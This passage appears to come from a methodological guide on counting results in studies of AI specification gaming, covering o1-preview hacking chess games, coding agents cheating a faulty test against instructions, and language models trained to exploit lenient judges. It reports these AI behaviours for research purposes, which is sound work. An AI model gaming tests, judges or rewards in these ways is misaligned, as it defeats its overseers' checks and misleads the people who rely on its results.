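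In this study, o1-preview hacked consistently in "dozens of runs" before 23 December 2024, but the researchers didn't keep the records. The 123 recorded runs all date from after 30 December, when the model's behaviour had become more varied, possibly because OpenAI had updated it. An entry should therefore give 44 of 123 as the reported count and mention the earlier runs separately. Under detection, it should say that the researchers checked every reasoning-model run by hand, which was sensible because their automatic judges disagreed in up to 25 percent of runs.

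Some models couldn't operate the game properly. Runs like that lower the hacking rate but aren't evidence that a model is reluctant to hack, so a contributor should report them beside *n*. Bondarenko and colleagues point out that a single task can't show how common specification gaming is.

Vaid's numbers are much larger, with 17 experiments and 20,111 "agents". An agent here is one session of a finished model, and Vaid counts it again in every round. One experiment had 408 agents working for three rounds, so it adds 1,224 to the total. The agents were solving programming problems with a faulty test, under instructions not to cheat it. In the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work, 133 of the 408 cheated. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading one sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who did not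 read it.

Sessions in the same team aren't fully independent after the first round, because agents read one another's code. The largest experiment had 9,167 agents, but they came from only 12 networks, so *n* is closer to 12 when comparing two kinds of network. Vaid acknowledges that the design had little power to make that comparison.

| Study | What *n* counts | Example | Trained models behind the example |
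|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Attempts at a task | 100 repeats of the sales prompt | 1 |
| Bondarenko and colleagues | Chess games | 44 of 123 for o1-preview | 1 |
| Vaid | Sessions, counted once per round | 133 of 408 for GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 |

### Why more attempts can't replace more training runs

Attempts are the right unit for someone deciding whether to use o1-preview, because that person will use the same trained model the researchers tested. A developer about to train a new model instead wants to know how often the training would produce a model that cheats.

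Suppose a team trains *m* models in the same way, tests each of them *r* times and averages the results. The standard error of the average is

√(*B*/*m* + *W*/(*mr*))

where *B* is the variance between the models' true cheating rates and *W* is the average variance between attempts by the same model. More attempts per model shrink only the second term.

In a hypothetical case, half of all training runs produce a model that cheats in 80 percent of attempts, and the other half produce one that never cheats. The average rate is 40 percent, *B* is 0.16 and *W* is 0.08. With 1,000 attempts by a single model, the standard error is 40 percentage points, because the result will be close to either 80 percent or zero. Spreading the 1,000 attempts over ten models reduces the standard error to 13 points.

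The Q\*bert result has this pattern. Pooling the test games of all three networks gives 8 of 90, or 9 percent, a rate that isn't representative of any of them.

### Studies that count training runs

Several 2026 papers report reward hacking, their usual term for specification gaming, across repeated training runs. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) has the most detailed counts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin trained a small language model on maths problems, with a second language model judging its answers. Some judges accept nonsense, such as an answer consisting only of the words "Thought process:", and the model being trained can learn to produce such answers.

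Lyu and colleagues defined exploitation in advance. Every ten steps, they collected 200 answers and measured the share that fitted a known pattern of nonsense, were wrong and fooled the judge. A run counted as exploitation if that share was at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs.

| Runs | *n* | *k* |
|---|---|---|
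| Hard problems, model primed with exploits | 21 | 12 |
| Easy problems, model primed with exploits | 12 | 0 |
| Hard problems, no priming | 3 | 0 |

The original model almost never produced these patterns (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the researchers first primed it by fine-tuning it on data that included them. The 12 of 21 figure therefore measures how often training amplified a habit the researchers had planted. The paper calls these runs "seeded", which a hurried coder could take to mean only that each had its own random seed. The 33 primed runs also started from three fine-tuned models, so they are not fully independent.

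One judge was exploited in 3 of 3 runs on hard problems, and the model it was built from was exploited in 1 of 3. Chance could produce that gap, but the first judge also accepted a lone curly bracket as a correct answer on 63 percent of problems, compared with 13 percent for the second. This makes a real difference between them more likely.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports that in all five seeds, training raised the rate at which an automatic checker accepted the answers, while the share of correct answers fell. The hacked share rose on average from 56 to 98 percent. This gives a count of 5 of 5 for cheating that grew during training. It doesn't show how often cheating starts, because the model was already cheating before the first step.

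A study can include many training runs and still omit *k*. Deng and colleagues recorded the step at which each run reached their 50 percent threshold for the onset of cheating, and they entered the last step for runs that never reached it. This makes it easy to calculate a median, but a run that began cheating at the very end looks the same as one that never reached the threshold. For the recipe with the lowest learning rate, every random split of its ten runs gave the same median. The most likely explanation is that none of the ten reached the threshold, which would make the count 0 of 10. The researchers plan to release the data, so readers should be able to check this.

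*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) plots its results seed by seed and is unusually clear about which runs it reports. One condition had more than the planned ten seeds because of an abandoned attempt to enlarge the experiment. The analysis uses ten seeds for every condition, regardless of the results, and the paper discloses the extra runs. An entry could record "10 reported, others excluded by a fixed rule".

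The compute needed for training limits how many runs an entry can report. A single run of the four-billion-parameter model that Deng and colleagues used took about 49 GPU-hours, so ten runs took about 490. Some small experiments also use only one seed, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* describes the lack of averages over several seeds as an important gap in its results. Developers of the largest models are unlikely to train ten copies just to see how many cheat. For such a model, an entry can give the number of attempts and say that they all came from one trained model, as in "44 of 123 chess games, one trained model".
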